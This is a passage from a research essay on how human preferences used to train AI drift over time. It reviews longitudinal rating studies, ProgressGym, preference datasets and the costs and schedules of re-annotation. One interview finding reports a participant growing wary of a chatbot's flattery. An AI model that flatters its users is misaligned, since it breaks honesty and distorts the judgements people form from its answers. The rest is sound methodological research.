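Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8 (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because there were only eight participants and trust was the only one of five qualities with a significant change. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the p-value was 0.068, presumably because only a few people made them.

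The interviews are more informative than the p-values. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. This changed what the participant knew about the answer, but not their standard for a good one. Researchers running a multi-year study could mistake such discoveries for a change in values if they don't record raters' reasons. Another participant said the repeated questions had made them warier of the chatbot's flattery, so the study itself may have changed some judgements. Including raters who take part only once, at the end, would show how large that effect is.

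### Simulating centuries with language models

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the wait by replacing people with language models. The researchers trained two sizes of Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the time. At each step, an AI system learns from the preferences of one century's model before the simulation advances a hundred years. The researchers compare the system's values with the historical model's on 19 dimensions, such as fairness. One task is to follow values as they change, and another is to anticipate later ones. In a third, the AI's outputs also influence the simulated people.

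With direct preference optimisation, a system updated every century scored 7.03 on the task of following changes over time, and methods that also projected the trend forward scored between 6.62 and 6.95. With RLHF, the scores ranged from 0.58 to 6.75, partly because some training runs damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They did not include a system that was never updated, so the benchmark doesn't show how much following the changes helps.

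The models used as stand-ins for people of the past are also doubtful. Qiu and colleagues report that their models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and their base model, Llama 3, had been trained on modern text before it was trained on any old books. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses a cleaner substitute, talkie-1930, which was trained only on English text published before 1930. The researchers collected its moral verdicts on 12 questions that make sense both then and now. But the people who published books and newspapers in the 1920s were not a representative sample of the public, and nobody can now survey the rest.

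*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses simulations and real ChatGPT conversations to study ProgressGym's concern about AI and people influencing each other. It found that the diversity of ideas in the conversations fell around the release of new model versions, and describes this as partial support for its theory. There was no comparison group, so changes in who was using ChatGPT could also explain the fall.

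### Preference datasets with dates and repeat raters

A good dataset for this question would have a date for every label, a lasting identifier for every rater and some items that raters judged more than once. The Arena log has dates and identifiers but no text. PRISM and its follow-up have text, dates and returning raters, but the raters wrote new prompts in 2025.

PRISM contains a few accidental repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in which the same rater scored identical responses to identical prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The paper searched only for disagreements, so these cases can't give a noise floor.

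*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which comes from 3,603 people in five countries who completed a median of 26 conversations each. The instruction to talk about something related to their values reused PRISM's wording. That makes the two datasets unusually comparable, but a labelling company supplied the later dataset's raters, so a difference between the datasets could come from the change of people rather than from drift.

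The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has 385,000 comparisons of Reddit comments. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the dataset treats a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another and got a higher score. The timestamps make a backtest possible, but nobody can follow individual voters from year to year.

*HorizonBench* (2026) simulates six months of conversations with users whose preferences change after life events, and includes the original preference as one of the wrong answers. A study with real people could likewise count how many of a model's errors match the old label. An outdated model should make more of those errors than a model that is merely inaccurate.

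### Practical obstacles

People drop out of long studies. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a US survey that kept 2,058 of its 2,509 participants through four rounds in about a month, with a $10 bonus for finishing. In PRISM, 35% of the raters took part in the follow-up after 22 months. At that rate, a study that needs 500 people at the end would need to recruit about 1,400, or about 4,000 if it lasts twice as long. Personal contact can help. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) reports an interview study of mobile privacy that began in 2014 with 31 people. The researchers kept in touch with them by phone, message and email, and the number taking part varied only slightly between rounds.

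Researchers should compare the first-round labels of annotators who stay in the panel with those of annotators who leave, in case the people whose views were changing left first. They also need to add new annotators, because a fixed panel grows older while the public gains new adults. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which studies how well crowds can judge misinformation, is a useful model for including both new and returning annotators. It repeated the same tasks every month from May to August 2020 with new workers, and separately invited earlier workers back. But returning workers usually got different items, so the study could not track how one person's label for the same item changed.

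Raters who return may remember distinctive items, even after a year. A study can divide its anchor items into sets and show each rater a different set in each round, or hold one set back from returning raters until the final year. Other raters from the same population label that set at the start to provide a baseline.

Models become unavailable even faster than raters. In the Arena study, the median pair of models, weighted by votes, received votes over only 2.1 months, and pairs that lasted at least six months supplied less than 3% of the votes. Raters can relabel anchor items using saved responses, but only a working copy of the model can answer new prompts. Models with downloadable weights are therefore safer than models that a company can withdraw.

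Paying raters need not be the largest expense. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 for all 530 people, before staff, computing and platform fees. Saving the models, labelling the anchor items twice and getting permission to contact raters again is harder, because someone has to do it years before there are any results. By then the developer may have replaced the model. A backtest on old labels can guide decisions in the meantime.

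### Results that would settle the schedule

To show that scheduled re-annotation is unnecessary, a study has to rule out a fall in agreement large enough to justify the cost of re-annotating. In the earlier example, each round costs $60,000 and each lost point of agreement costs $4,000 a month. At those costs, one round halfway through a model's 24 months of use pays for itself only if agreement falls by more than 4 × 60,000 / (4,000 × 24²), or about 0.10 points a month, which is 2.5 points over the two years.

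Suppose raters relabel the anchor items after two years and change 18% of the labels, and their agreement with the archived model falls by 0.5 points. With 1,000 anchor items, the 95% confidence interval extends to a loss of 3.1 points, so relabelling might still have been worthwhile. With 3,000 items, it extends only to a loss of 2.0 points, and the developer could safely have skipped relabelling. The result would have to hold for each important topic and for people with little exposure to the model.

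A backtest could also support the conclusion that relabelling adds nothing. It would do so if a model trained on old labels and a model trained on new labels for the same items agreed equally well with current raters, even if both agreed with them much less than a model trained on newer items did.

Comparing trigger-based re-annotation with a fixed schedule requires labels more often than once a year. If agreement is 6 points lower at an annual check, a steady decline would mean it was an average of 3 points lower over the year. A sudden drop just after the previous check would make that average nearly 6 points, and a drop just before the latest check would make it almost zero. Monthly labels would distinguish these cases. Researchers could then replay both policies on the same record with equal budgets that cover monitoring and false alarms. They should set the trigger's limits using the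 early years and test it on the later ones.

The evaluation would have to show that, over many separate changes, triggered re-annotation loses less total agreement between old feedback and current judgement than re-annotation on a fixed schedule. With only one change, the fixed schedule could do better by chance if a round happened to fall the day after the change. For their interviewing agent, Zhang and Esposito estimated that an evaluation stayed informative for about five weeks, but the estimate was imprecise because it depended on a few abrupt changes.

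A developer with 40 topics could randomly assign half to be re-annotated on a fixed schedule and half to be re-annotated when a trigger occurs, then compare the results after two or three years. If the trigger does better only on topics with dated events, such as guideline revisions, the other topics should stay on the fixed schedule.
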